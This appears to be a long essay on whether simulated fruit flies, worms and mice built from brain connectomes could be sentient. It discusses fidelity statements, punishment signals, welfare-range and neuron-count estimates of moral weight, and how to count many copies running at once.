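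The choice of Doom may not reveal much about cruelty, because programmers have long enjoyed making Doom run on unlikely devices, and somebody also built the flies a heaven. Still, the worry resembles Kant's argument that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people harder towards one another. Nobody seems to have studied whether playing with simulated flies has any such effect. Conversely, people who kept hearing that software was suffering might become less willing to believe that animals suffer.

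### Fidelity statements

Birch defines suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if people take fewer precautions than the risk warrants. He would have panels of citizens assess possible precautions by asking whether each is permissible in principle, does enough, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar risks. Strict rules on simulated flies would have trouble meeting the consistency test because the law gives living flies so little protection.

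A cheap and useful step would be for anyone who releases a model to publish a short account of what it includes and how well it matches the animal. This addresses the premise about which there is most doubt. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with a living brain's, both while the fly is doing something and while it isn't. It suggests asking:

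- whether the digital fly's internal compass behaves like a real one
- whether the model switches between states as a fly does
- whether it carries the memories of an individual fly.

Those questions are mainly about accuracy. A statement written with welfare in mind should also cover whether the model has working nociceptors, whether it includes neuromodulators, whether harm leaves lasting changes in it, and who decided what counts as punishment. A hobbyist could answer all this in a paragraph on the project's page. Wormuth has already answered part of it in his warning about DOOMFLY's learning.

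On March 10, 2026, Eon Systems announced plans for a more ambitious standard, a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads. It said it was drafting the framework, would ask for input, and expected to share it in the "medium-term future". There was no sign of a published version by early October. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, there was still no peer-reviewed paper on the embodied fly by mid-October.

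Eon can build on earlier work. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, has a section on levels of emulation and success criteria. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Eon's Philip Shiu, have scored existing models on ten dimensions. It would help if people outside the company took part, because a company that wants to sell uploads would benefit from a generous scale. Carboncopies is developing its own ethics framework for brain emulation.

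Eon's plans to upload people also commit it to the view that software can feel. Eon Systems wrote in its March 8 announcement that a successful high-fidelity upload "should feel like you", which would be impossible if software could not feel. Since Eon relies on this premise for people, it has no good reason to dismiss it for flies. The more accurate it claims its simulated fly is, the more care it should take with the simulation.

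### Punishment signals

Sending a punishment signal to a simulated fly is defensible if somebody learns something from it. Wormuth was testing whether the signal would teach the model to play, so far without success. According to Qubit, visitors to his website can watch the model play live. He could keep the signal for short tests, with a replayed signal as a control, and switch it off in the live version, since nobody has shown that it improves the model's play.

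Precautions also need some evidence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Birch described an imaginary person who forbids antibacterial soap on Tuesdays because it hurts bacteria, but allows it on Wednesdays. The person is unreasonable because no evidence favours one day over the other. There is a little evidence for being careful with the PPL101 neurons, which help teach living flies what to avoid. The case for building a fly heaven, such as a simulated meadow, is weaker, because the meadow would benefit the model only if something in the model makes flowers good for it.

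Bradley and Saad imagine a company that emulates flies, mice and monkeys, then builds a human emulation called Emma by trial and error. After long tuning, Emma can do almost no useful work, but she resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic and plausibly has fragments of experience. The case should make developers more cautious about models that work badly, because a model that resembles a brain closely enough to feel anything might still feel something when it fails at a task. Today's fly models probably do not resemble a fly's brain closely enough for this to be a serious worry.

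### When to look again

Precautions should increase as it becomes less doubtful that these models are owed moral concern. It would be reasonable to review a model if it has working nociceptors, if its chemistry or synapses stay changed after an injury, or if it predicts how injured flies behave without being tuned to data from injured flies. A whole-brain model of a mouse should trigger a review whatever its quality, because few people doubt that mice are sentient.

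Birch's book proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency. He takes the idea from animal research, where scientists need permission and must disclose the harms and benefits they expect. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on AI, which Birch thinks would be unimaginably hard to achieve. For lab-grown human brain tissue, Birch suggests that any ban should apply only to the types that become sentience candidates, not to the whole field. The same approach would suit brain models, since a ban on models with lasting injury responses would leave most fly research untouched.

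A licence for companies would cover Eon but not a hobbyist with a laptop. The male fly's connectome is free to download, and Webb links to a list of hundreds of demos. The laboratories that release maps and code are better placed to influence hobbyists. They could publish a template for fidelity statements alongside the data and ask people not to add punishment signals without a purpose.

Settling these rules early has an advantage. Bradley and Saad argue that people can judge the interests of brain emulations fairly now because useful ones are not imminent, so nobody has an incentive to discount those interests. Fair judgment will be harder once companies make money from emulations.

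### Weighing models against living flies

Rules that make models harder to use could lead researchers to experiment on more living flies. On the illustrative figures above, a living fly is 400 times as likely to be sentient as its model. The three-premise argument starts from the animal's sentience, so under it a model can never be more likely to be sentient than the animal.

Models can already reduce the number of flies used in some experiments. Shiu and colleagues used about 1,060 flies to screen 106 cell types. Testing only the types the model picked out would have taken 110 flies and still found ten of the 14 types that lift the proboscis. The full screen was needed to find out how far to trust the model, but a laboratory that now wants a first list of neurons to study can get most of it without using a thousand flies.

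The experiments most likely to cause pain are harder to replace with simulations. To stand in for Khuong's amputated flies, a model would need working nociceptors and a lasting response to injury, each of which would make it both a better substitute and a stronger candidate for moral concern. Even so, on the same illustrative figures, a model certain to capture what matters would have a 10% chance of being sentient, compared with 40% for the fly. If the experience would be equally bad for both, replacing flies with simulations would reduce expected suffering as long as researchers ran fewer than four simulations for each fly spared.

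## How should moral weight grow from worm to fly to mouse to human?

Researchers who replace flies with simulated flies can at least assume that an injury would be about as bad for the copy as for the original. Nobody can assume that an injury would be about as bad for a fly as for a mouse, which Eon Systems wants to emulate next.

How much a being matters depends on three questions:

1. Does it count at all? If moral status rests on sentience, this asks whether the being can feel anything good or bad.
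2. How much can it gain or lose? Its welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in, compared with a human's.
3. Do equal gains and losses count equally, whoever has them?

Let $p$ be the chance that a being is sentient, $r$ its welfare range if it is, $s$ the weight of its interests compared with equal human interests, and $f$ the share of its range that an injury takes away. The expected badness of the injury is then

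$$p \times r \times s \times f.$$

Suppose a fly has a 40% chance of being sentient, its welfare range is 1% of a human's, and a burn lowers its welfare by half of that range. If equal interests count equally, $s$ is 1 and the expected loss is $0.4 \times 0.01 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.002$, which is as bad as a person losing 0.2% of the human welfare range.

### Does status come in degrees?

Unitarians hold that $s$ is 1 for every sentient being, so a fly's pain counts as much as an equally intense human pain. Hierarchicalists think that some beings have a higher status and that the same pain counts for more in them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchical view in which status rises with mental sophistication.

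If a mouse and a woman had equally unpleasant headaches and there were only one painkiller, most people would give it to the woman. Unitarians can usually explain this without ranking her above the mouse, because her headache may also ruin her day's work or make her worry about a tumour. If the example rules out those extra harms, hierarchicalists still think she should get the painkiller, while unitarians suspect a bias towards our own species.

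One problem for hierarchicalism is that a newborn baby has a less sophisticated mind than an adult, but few would accept that its pain counts for less. Hierarchicalists can answer that status depends on what is normal for a being's species. But a program has no species, so this answer leaves the status of a simulated mouse unclear. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compared the welfare of farmed species in 2021 and 2022, considers hierarchicalism very hard to defend and assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

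Anyone who accepts degrees of status should avoid counting simplicity twice. If the fly's simple brain is the reason for setting both $r$ and $s$ at 0.01, the fly's pain counts for 1 part in 10,000 because of a single fact about the fly.

### Counting neurons

Several writers have proposed neuron counts as a stand-in for moral weight. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested them as a "very rough heuristic" in a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*. If an animal has $N$ neurons, its weight relative to a human is

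$$w = \left(\frac{N}{86 \text{ billion}}\right)^a.$$

With $a = 1$, weight rises in proportion to the number of neurons. With $a = 1/2$, it rises with the square root.

| Animal | Neurons | Linear weight | Square-root weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 4 in a billion | 0.00006 |
| Fly | about 140,000 | 2 in a million | 0.001 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 8 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 | 1 |

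The choice of $a$ matters most for the smallest animals. Switching from linear to square-root scaling multiplies the mouse's weight by 35, the fly's by almost 800 and the worm's by about 17,000.

Nobody has measured $a$. One speculative argument for the square root starts with an animal that evolves $n$ times as many neurons for signalling pain. It would overreact to every injury unless evolution also made the pain less intense or made behaviour respond less to pain of a given intensity. If evolution split the correction equally between the two, the pain would end up $\sqrt{n}$ times as intense instead of $n$ times. But there is no evidence that the split would be equal.

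The result also depends on which neurons one counts. One could leave out the cerebellum, since much of its work is unconscious in people. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 52 million of the mouse's neurons. The human cerebellum has roughly 69 billion. Without these neurons, the mouse's linear weight barely changes, to about 1 in 1,000, but the fly's rises about fivefold, to 8 in a million. One could also leave out the neurons that process vision, which are more than half of those in the fly's brain. Counting only neurons in the cortex would give the fly a weight of zero, but this assumes that consciousness requires a cortex, which scientists still dispute.

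### What neuron counts can tell us

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, written for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight. The best one is that feelings require a minimum number of neurons. Pain, for example, seems to require some representation of the body, some way to register intensity and some link to behaviour, and each of these takes neurons.

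A second argument starts from the idea that larger brains can make finer distinctions between good and bad. Shriver describes two possibilities, which he takes from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Extra levels of feeling might fit between the existing extremes, like half-degree marks added to a thermometer, or they might push the extremes further apart. Only the second would increase the animal's welfare range, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it. The animal-welfare researchers Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim similarly distinguish resolution from range. On their account, an animal could make fine distinctions between mild feelings without being capable of extreme ones.

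Shriver's main objection is that what neurons do matters more than how many there are. He imagines a small network in which someone replaces one direct connection with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the network would now matter 62.5% more, even though it turns every input into the same output as before. Real brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, so the example is artificial, but it still undermines the idea that weight depends on the number of neurons as such.

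Studies of people don't support a simple link between the number of neurons and the intensity of experience either. Some brain areas are larger in people who are more sensitive to pain, but people with chronic pain often have less tissue in areas that process it. In 2013 researchers trained a program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. It relied on reduced activity in some areas as well as increased activity in others.

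Differences in intelligence don't justify scaling moral weight by neuron count. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and bees do things scientists once thought needed large brains. It is also unclear why a more intelligent animal should suffer more. A person in pain can tell herself that it will soon be over, but a simpler animal may not be able to.

Shriver concludes that using neuron counts is better than ignoring animals altogether, but that they should be only one part of a combined measure. They seem more useful for judging whether an animal can feel at all than for judging how intensely it feels. A worm's 302 neurons are some reason to doubt that it has the machinery for feeling. But if both a fly and a mouse can feel pain, the mouse's having 500 times as many neurons is little evidence of how much worse its pain can be.

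### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities tried to estimate welfare ranges from what animals can do. It assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It then considered three functions such experiences might have: representing things as good or bad, giving an animal a common scale for comparing options, and helping it learn. For each function, the researchers listed traits that might vary with the intensity of feeling, such as reversal learning, the ability to switch to another behaviour when the current one stops bringing a reward. They searched the literature for evidence of more than 100 such traits in 11 farmed species.

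The team combined the results in several models and left some models out of the final estimates. It dropped one, for example, because critics could accuse it of favouring animals. To handle uncertainty, it ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and record how widely the answers vary. It made a partial adjustment for how fast an animal's experience might run, based on the fastest flicker the animal can see. Finally, it adjusted each estimate for the probability that the species is sentient. These are some of the results, with a human at 1:

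| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

Fruit flies, nematodes and mice were not among the 11 species. Black soldier flies belong to the same order as fruit flies, and their median is about 10 times the fruit fly's square-root weight and 8,000 times its linear weight. These ratios would be larger without the adjustment for sentience. For mice, the closest guide is the team's judgement about pigs, chickens, carp and salmon. The team is 65% confident that, if these animals are sentient, their ranges are within a factor of ten of a human's. A range of at least 0.1 for a mouse would be more than 100 times its linear weight.

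An estimate of 0.5 for pigs means roughly that a pig's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's, not that two pigs are worth one person. Comparing whole lives also requires multiplying by lifespan. An animal with an estimate of 0.5 that lives 10 years has about a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives 80.

Rethink Priorities discusses many of the obvious weaknesses in its estimates. Its median estimate for bees is higher than its median for salmon, which the team finds implausible but sees no principled way to correct. It scored each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees, so parental care in chickens counts the same as parental care in people. The researchers rarely found evidence that an animal lacks a trait, perhaps because scientists seldom publish such findings, so the scores may be too high. But the team also treated missing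 data as evidence against sentience and for larger differences between species, which lowers the scores of little-studied animals such as insects.

The welfare range estimates assume hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that using another theory would probably change them by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories.

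A deeper problem is that the traits may not measure how intense an animal's experiences are. An animal that can switch quickly between tasks is more flexible, but nobody has shown that its pain is worse. Rethink Priorities has no independent way to check its estimates and calls them placeholders. For insects, the wide ranges are more informative than the medians. The black soldier fly estimate runs from 0 to almost 0.2, which rules out very little but is a reason not to be certain that the fly's weight is a few millionths.

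### What counts as a neuron in software?

All of these measures have another problem when applied to a simulation, because a programmer can change the measured quantity without changing anything that seems to matter.

Shiu's model represents each neuron with a single equation. Whether these simulated neurons should count toward moral weight depends on why we count neurons. If consciousness is a physical property of nervous tissue, none of the model's 127,400 simulated neurons count. If we count neurons as a measure of processing capacity, each simulated neuron should count in proportion to the processing it does, which is less than a living neuron does. Counting it as a full neuron would then overstate how much processing the model does.

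Only 455 neurons fired when Shiu's model received simulated sugar. Deleting the rest beforehand would have cut the neuron count by a factor of 280 without changing the activity in that run. A functionalist might object that the silent neurons matter because they would have fired in other circumstances. Even then, they matter because of what they would do, and their number is only a rough guide to that.

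Shriver also mentions Tomasik's suggestion that the proportion of active neurons might matter more than the total number, so a small brain with most of its neurons active in pain could suffer more than a large brain with few active. On that measure, the sugar run scores about 0.4% in the full model, but it would score 100% if a programmer had first deleted the silent neurons.

Moral weight would grow more steeply from worm to fly if it scaled with synapses rather than neurons. The worm has about 17 chemical synapses per neuron and the fly about 390. From worm to fly, the number of neurons grows about 460-fold and the number of synapses about 11,000-fold. But a fly model usually stores all the synapses from one neuron to another as a single number. The male fly's map has 125 million synapses, while the program DOOMFLY has 25.6 million connections. Using the fly's synapse count for the program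 would therefore treat merged synapses as separate parts.

Counting computations is a worse measure, because the count depends on how the program is written. Halving the simulation's time step would require about twice as much arithmetic to produce nearly the same activity, while more efficient code would produce identical activity with less arithmetic.

The best available measure of a model's moral weight is probably which of the animal's functions it preserves. This fits Shriver's argument that what a circuit does matters more than its size. This measure would give Shiu's model a little credit for weighing bitter against sweet, and Asis's model a little more for learning to avoid an odour. Neither would get credit for hunger, lasting fear or protecting an injury. A checklist of functions could still be gamed, so a function should count only if the model performs it for the same reasons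 as the animal.

Even this measure gives us little information about intensity. Bob Fischer, a philosopher who worked on the welfare ranges, thinks estimating them for AI systems is "basically intractable" under hedonism for now, because we have no reason to think any state in an AI system is of the same type as one in a living organism. He thinks the problem is easier on other theories of welfare. His objection applies less to connectome-based models than to most AI, because their makers are trying to copy an animal's states, but nobody knows whether they have copied the ones that matter for welfare.

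Wormuth could make the punishment signal in DOOMFLY ten times stronger, perhaps beyond anything a living fly's neurons could produce. The larger number need not mean a worse feeling, because multiplying every reward and punishment in a learning program by ten leaves its best strategy unchanged.

Without better evidence, it makes sense to treat an animal's welfare range as a provisional ceiling for its model. The only reason to think a fly model has a fly's welfare range is that it resembles a fly, and current models do so only partly. Using the Rethink Priorities figures this way requires first removing their adjustment for the probability of sentience. The chance that a model is sentient already includes the doubt about the living animal, so multiplying by both would count that doubt twice.

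### Where the evidence strengthens between fly and mouse

The evidence for sentience does not grow steadily with brain size. The larval zebrafish brain, which researchers expect to map completely next, is about as large as a fly's, so size alone would give the two animals about the same moral weight. But zebrafish are vertebrates, so their brains share a basic plan with ours, including the midbrain region that Klein and Barron link to experience. Birch classes all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates and thinks further research should concentrate on young and larval ones. A fish larva may therefore have a brain plan better suited to sentience than a fly's, but it is a less mature animal.

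The evidence next gets stronger with adult fish. Birch thinks there is strong evidence that fish are sentient, but some scientists doubt it because fish lack a mammal's cortex. Bird brains are substantially similar to mammal brains but are organised differently, and the two lineages separated at least 170 million years ago. Anyone who accepts that birds are sentient therefore accepts that sentience doesn't require a mammalian brain.

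The objection about the cortex does not apply to the mouse. The remaining doubts come mainly from theories that tie consciousness to a part of the prefrontal cortex best developed in primates. Birch has met very few people who can sustain a doubt that all mammals are sentient. The mouse is therefore a major step up on the first of the three questions, even for someone who thinks its pains are no more intense than a fly's. A living mouse's chance of being sentient is close to 100%, so if a living fly's is 40%, moving to the mouse raises $p$ by at most a factor of 2.5. Weighting linearly by neuron count would raise the weight by a factor of 500.

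### How close is a simulated mouse?

No complete map of a mouse brain exists. The largest finished piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, published by the MICrONS consortium in April 2025. It contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, according to the NIH press release *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025). More than 150 scientists worked on it for over seven years. Software traced most of the wiring, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals.

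The NIH started a larger programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023, with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes the programme's aim as a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain. Two of the projects each aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. One, a $33 million effort led from Harvard to map part of the hippocampus, was affected by changes in NIH funding in early 2025 but seems to have continued without that support. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google is involved in the Harvard project, still described their goal for the mouse as mapping a portion of its brain.

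Imaging the whole brain would be expensive but feasible. The main obstacle is correcting the mistakes software makes when tracing neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of $200 to 300 million for imaging and another $7 to 21 billion for human proofreading. New methods could cut the proofreading cost. The nonprofit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of 18 proteins, so software can recognise two fragments as parts of the same cell. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as single-colour methods.

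Even with a perfect map of a mouse brain, researchers would still need to know how its neurons behave, the same problem that has held up worm models for decades. They cannot record all the neurons in a mouse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or about 1.4% of the brain, at two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a mouse emulation would have to predict what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably even in a fly.

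Existing models cover parts of the mouse brain. In 2020 the Allen Institute built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. It led to predictions about the cortex's wiring, some of which other researchers have confirmed. Another group trained an artificial network on recordings from mice watching films, and it predicted how the animals' neurons would respond to new films. Like the worm networks that forecast activity, it doesn't reproduce the underlying biology.

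In March 2026, Eon Systems planned to emulate the mouse's 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder. Computers may well be able to run 70 million simple neurons by then, because researchers have already run simplified networks close to the size of a human brain. But nobody has scheduled a map of the whole mouse brain for 2028, and without one Eon would have to infer most of the wiring or train it. The model would then have as many neurons as a mouse, and so the same moral weight if we only counted neurons, but it might preserve few of the functions that make the mouse's sentience so hard to doubt.

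The MICrONS cube, a mapped piece of mouse visual cortex, has about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, and almost ten times as many synapses. An accurate simulation of it would rank close to a fly by neuron count and above one by synapse count. But the cube has no way to register injury, hunger or reward. Someone who bases moral weight on which functions a simulation preserves would have less reason to worry about it than about an equally accurate simulation of a whole fly.

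Birch's rule for lab-grown human brain tissue is a better test for partial mouse models than size. He would treat such tissue as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. By that rule, a simulated mouse cortex would deserve much more caution once someone connected it to a simulated brainstem that did this, even though the brainstem would add relatively few neurons.

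## Do vast numbers of simulated worms and flies add up to a serious moral concern?

One simulated fly may matter so little that almost any human purpose outweighs it. But a programmer can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and enough tiny concerns might add up to a large one. Bradley and Saad point out that brain emulations would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so whoever built one could soon run a great many copies.

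### What a simulated fly costs to run

Shiu's fly model runs on an ordinary computer, though more slowly than a living fly thinks. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, compared standard simulation software called Brian 2 with 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning that they keep memory and processing close together, roughly as a brain does. The team measured how many seconds each took to simulate one second of brain activity:

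| Hardware | Sugar test, about 0.3% of neurons active | Every neuron firing 5 times a second | Every neuron firing 40 times a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 on a conventional computer | 4.4 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.8 |

The neuromorphic chips are about 80 times faster in the sugar test, but they lose most of that advantage when many neurons fire. Cheaper hardware can also simulate the fly in real time. In *FPGAFly*, Ye Ziyang of the University of Tokyo used a single low-cost chip that simulated a tenth of a second in 0.087 seconds on average, though it ran slower than real time when the input was very strong.

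Large computing clusters mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), and Zanichelli and colleagues write that a single one can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. It could probably run several. Ye calculates that updating every neuron in the fly model each 0.1 milliseconds means moving about 17 gigabytes of data a second. A recent data-centre GPU can move roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second, which gives an upper limit of

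$$\frac{3{,}000}{17} \approx 176 \text{ flies per GPU}.$$

Real programs would run fewer, because they also have to deliver the spikes, and GPUs handle irregular wiring inefficiently. At 10 flies per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could run a million flies in real time. The total would be 100,000 at one fly per GPU and 10 million at 100 per GPU. Simulating bodies would take more computation, though *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) describes software that simulates many bodies at once on a single GPU.

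A worm with equally simple neurons would need about 1/550 as much computing as a fly. More realistic models would need much more. If adding branching neurons and neuromodulators made a fly model require 1,000 times as much computing and made it 100 times as likely to be sentient, the same cluster could run only 1,000 flies, and the expected amount of feeling in it would fall to a tenth.

### Multiplying three uncertain numbers

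Let $N$ be the number of copies, with $p$ and $r$ again standing for the chance of sentience and the welfare range. If equal interests count equally, then

$$N \times p \times r$$

is the number of people whose suffering would be equally bad in expectation, supposing that each fly and each person loses the same share of their range for the same length of time.

| Estimate | Copies | Chance of sentience | Welfare range | Equivalent number of people |
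|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000002 | 0.00002 |
| Middle | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| High | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The lowest welfare range comes from scaling in proportion to neuron count, and the middle one from scaling with its square root. The highest is close to Rethink Priorities' median for black soldier flies. None of these inputs is absurd, yet the high estimate is 50 million times the low one. The welfare range contributes a factor of 5,000, and the number of copies and the chance of sentience contribute a factor of 100 each.

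On the middle estimate, a simulated fly counts for a millionth of a person, so a billion of them would count for 1,000 people. Matching the interests of all 8 billion people would take 8,000 trillion flies, or 8 billion clusters of this size. Even on the high estimate, it would take 8 million clusters. Simulated flies therefore could not outweigh humanity on any hardware anyone is likely to build soon, but they could plausibly matter as much as a large group of people.

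Published experiments are far smaller. To test how well their model finds odours, Minnick and colleagues ran 20 simulated flies through nine arenas with three versions of the wiring, for a total of 540 runs. On the middle estimate, those runs are equivalent to about 0.0005 of a person, and the flies were looking for food smells, not being punished.

The expected total also doesn't show how the risk is spread. A million copies of one program are probably either all sentient or all not. If so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of sentience means a 99.9% chance that none can feel and a 0.1% chance that all million can, which would matter as much as 1,000 people. The expected total is the same as for 1,000 flies that are certain to be sentient, but many people would treat the two cases differently.

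### The rebugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that if we judge populations by their total welfare, an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller number with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Jeff Sebo (2023) named the insect version, in which enough insects will outweigh any number of humans if each insect has even a little welfare.

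Living flies already raise this problem. If a fly has a 40% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.001 relative to a human's, 2,500 flies count for as much as one person. Simulation makes the problem harder to dismiss, because people could choose to create flies in vast numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", which at the extreme could mean exterminating people in favour of microbes or ecstatic supercomputers.

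One could accept the conclusion, since our intuitions about huge numbers are poor. Imagining a trillion suffering flies feels no worse than imagining a million. Accepting it in principle wouldn't justify harming people today, because nobody knows how to make insects happier by sacrificing humans. But if someone found a reliable way, people who accept the conclusion would have to endorse using it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that humanity might instead find the result absurd enough to reject any principle that requires it. That is reasonable, though humans aren't neutral judges of how much humans matter.

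Another option is to deny that small interests can add up to outweigh much larger ones. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match. Most people would free him no matter how many millions were watching. On this view, no number of simulated flies could outweigh a human life, but they could still outweigh something trivial, such as a programmer's wish to leave a punishment signal on.

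It is hard to decide which interests are close enough to add together. Suppose that enough flies can outweigh a fish, enough fish can outweigh a mouse, and enough mice can outweigh a person. It seems to follow that enough flies can outweigh a person. Those who would add together only interests that are close enough have to deny that outweighing carries over from one step to the next, which is hard to reconcile with making consistent choices.

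People who are unimpressed by tiny chances could round them down to zero. Because copies of one program share the same chance of being sentient, a model below the threshold would count for nothing even if a trillion copies were running. With a cut-off at 1 in 1,000, though, a trillion flies would matter as much as about a million people if the chance were 1 in 999, and not at all if it were 1 in 1,001. Rounding down can also hide risks that add up. If 1,000 laboratories built different models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one was sentient would be

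$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Finally, one could reject total welfare as the measure of a population. Using average welfare instead avoids Parfit's conclusion, because adding barely happy lives lowers the average. But average welfare is a poor measure of suffering, because it implies that a world containing only a million simulated flies in equal pain is no worse than a world containing just one of them. A better alternative is to keep adding up suffering but deny that creating extra happy beings makes the world better.

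Much of this dispute doesn't affect decisions about today's models, because the alternative to running a million simulated flies is more often a game demo with fewer players or an experiment with fewer repeats than a human death. Even people who reject the rebugnant conclusion can think that the possible suffering of many flies outweighs those losses.

### Do identical copies count separately?

Two runs of a program can be exactly the same, unlike two living flies. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines scanning the brain of Alice, who is dying, and running the rest of her life as software. The computer has no contact with the outside world and uses the same random numbers each time, so every run is identical. Kent asks whether running Alice's happy life $N$ times is as good as running the lives of $N$ different people once each.

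If all the runs are certain to finish, Kent sees no reason to care whether they happen at the same time or one after another. He finds it harder to dismiss the feeling that repeats are worth less. In the strong version, which he calls replication futility, repeats add nothing. In the weaker version, replication inferiority, they add something, but less than new lives would. A simple formula can represent both:

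$$V(N) = N^k \times V(1),$$

where $V(N)$ is the value of $N$ identical runs. If $k = 1$, every run counts fully, and if $k = 0$, only one counts. With a million runs and $k = 1/2$, the total is 1,000 times the value of one run. The middle estimate would then fall from one person to a thousandth of a person, and with $k = 0$ it would fall to a millionth.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Part of his case is that if they shared one experience, torturing someone would add no pain to a universe large enough to contain every possible brain state, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. According to Tomasik, Bostrom's thought experiments also suggest that consciousness could vary in degree with how reliable a computer's parts are and how many of its circuits run in parallel. For example, if a computer simulating a fly carried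 out every step twice to catch errors, it is unclear whether it would be running one fly, two, or something in between.

Kent's intuitions are about good lives, and they are less convincing for pain. Suppose someone has simulated an hour of Alice in agony and wants to run the same simulation again. Few people would say the second run is harmless because the first already contained the same agony. If repeats of pain count fully and repeats of happiness don't, we need to explain the difference.

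Exact copies are also rare in practice, because a researcher learns nothing from running the same simulation twice. Minnick and colleagues gave each of their 20 flies different random inputs and starting conditions. But Kent argues that tiny differences can't matter much, because if a second identical life adds nothing, a second life that differs only in one slightly different shade of red should add almost nothing.

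It isn't obvious how to measure similarity for a fly model, because two runs can differ in their individual spikes but have nearly the same overall activity. Ye compared two versions of the same network that stored the neurons' states with different precision. Only about 42% of the spikes matched exactly, but the overall activity had a correlation above 0.99, and both versions gave the same answers for all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

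Discounting similar lives would affect living animals too. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is really very different from another's, and asks the same about flatworms. Laboratory worms of one strain are almost genetically identical and live in similar dishes. If the thousandth simulated worm counts for less because it resembles the others, the same seems to be true of the thousandth living worm. Yet being burned presumably hurts an animal just as much if another animal has been burned in the same way.

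### Speed, pauses and replays

With a coarser time step, Wang and colleagues' 12 chips simulated a second of the sugar test in 12 milliseconds. A simulated minute would take about 0.7 seconds on the chips and about 4.4 minutes in Brian 2. If the model were in pain for that minute, functionalists should say that both runs contain about the same amount of pain, because the model passes through nearly the same states in the same order. If clock time mattered, the slower run would contain about 350 times as much pain, and moving the simulation to a faster computer would reduce the fly's suffering. People who tie experience to the hardware, as integrated information theory does, can reject this reasoning because the two machines are physically different.

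If functionalists are right, we should count simulated time. A cluster that runs a million flies in real time for a day produces a million fly-days. Running 12,500 flies at 80 times real speed for a day produces the same total. Speed by itself therefore doesn't add to the concern, but cheaper computing does, because the same budget buys more simulated time.

Neuroscientists have good reasons to want faster simulations. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a model of a small patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time, and they report that modellers want to reach 100 times. At that speed, simulating a fly's two-month life would take about 14 hours. Fast simulation is especially useful for studying how connections change over long periods, and lasting changes are among the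 features that would make a model a better candidate for sentience.

Development might account for much of the simulated time. In Bradley and Saad's story, the human emulation Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her mind even partly works. A company that counted only the copies it sold would leave out that development time.

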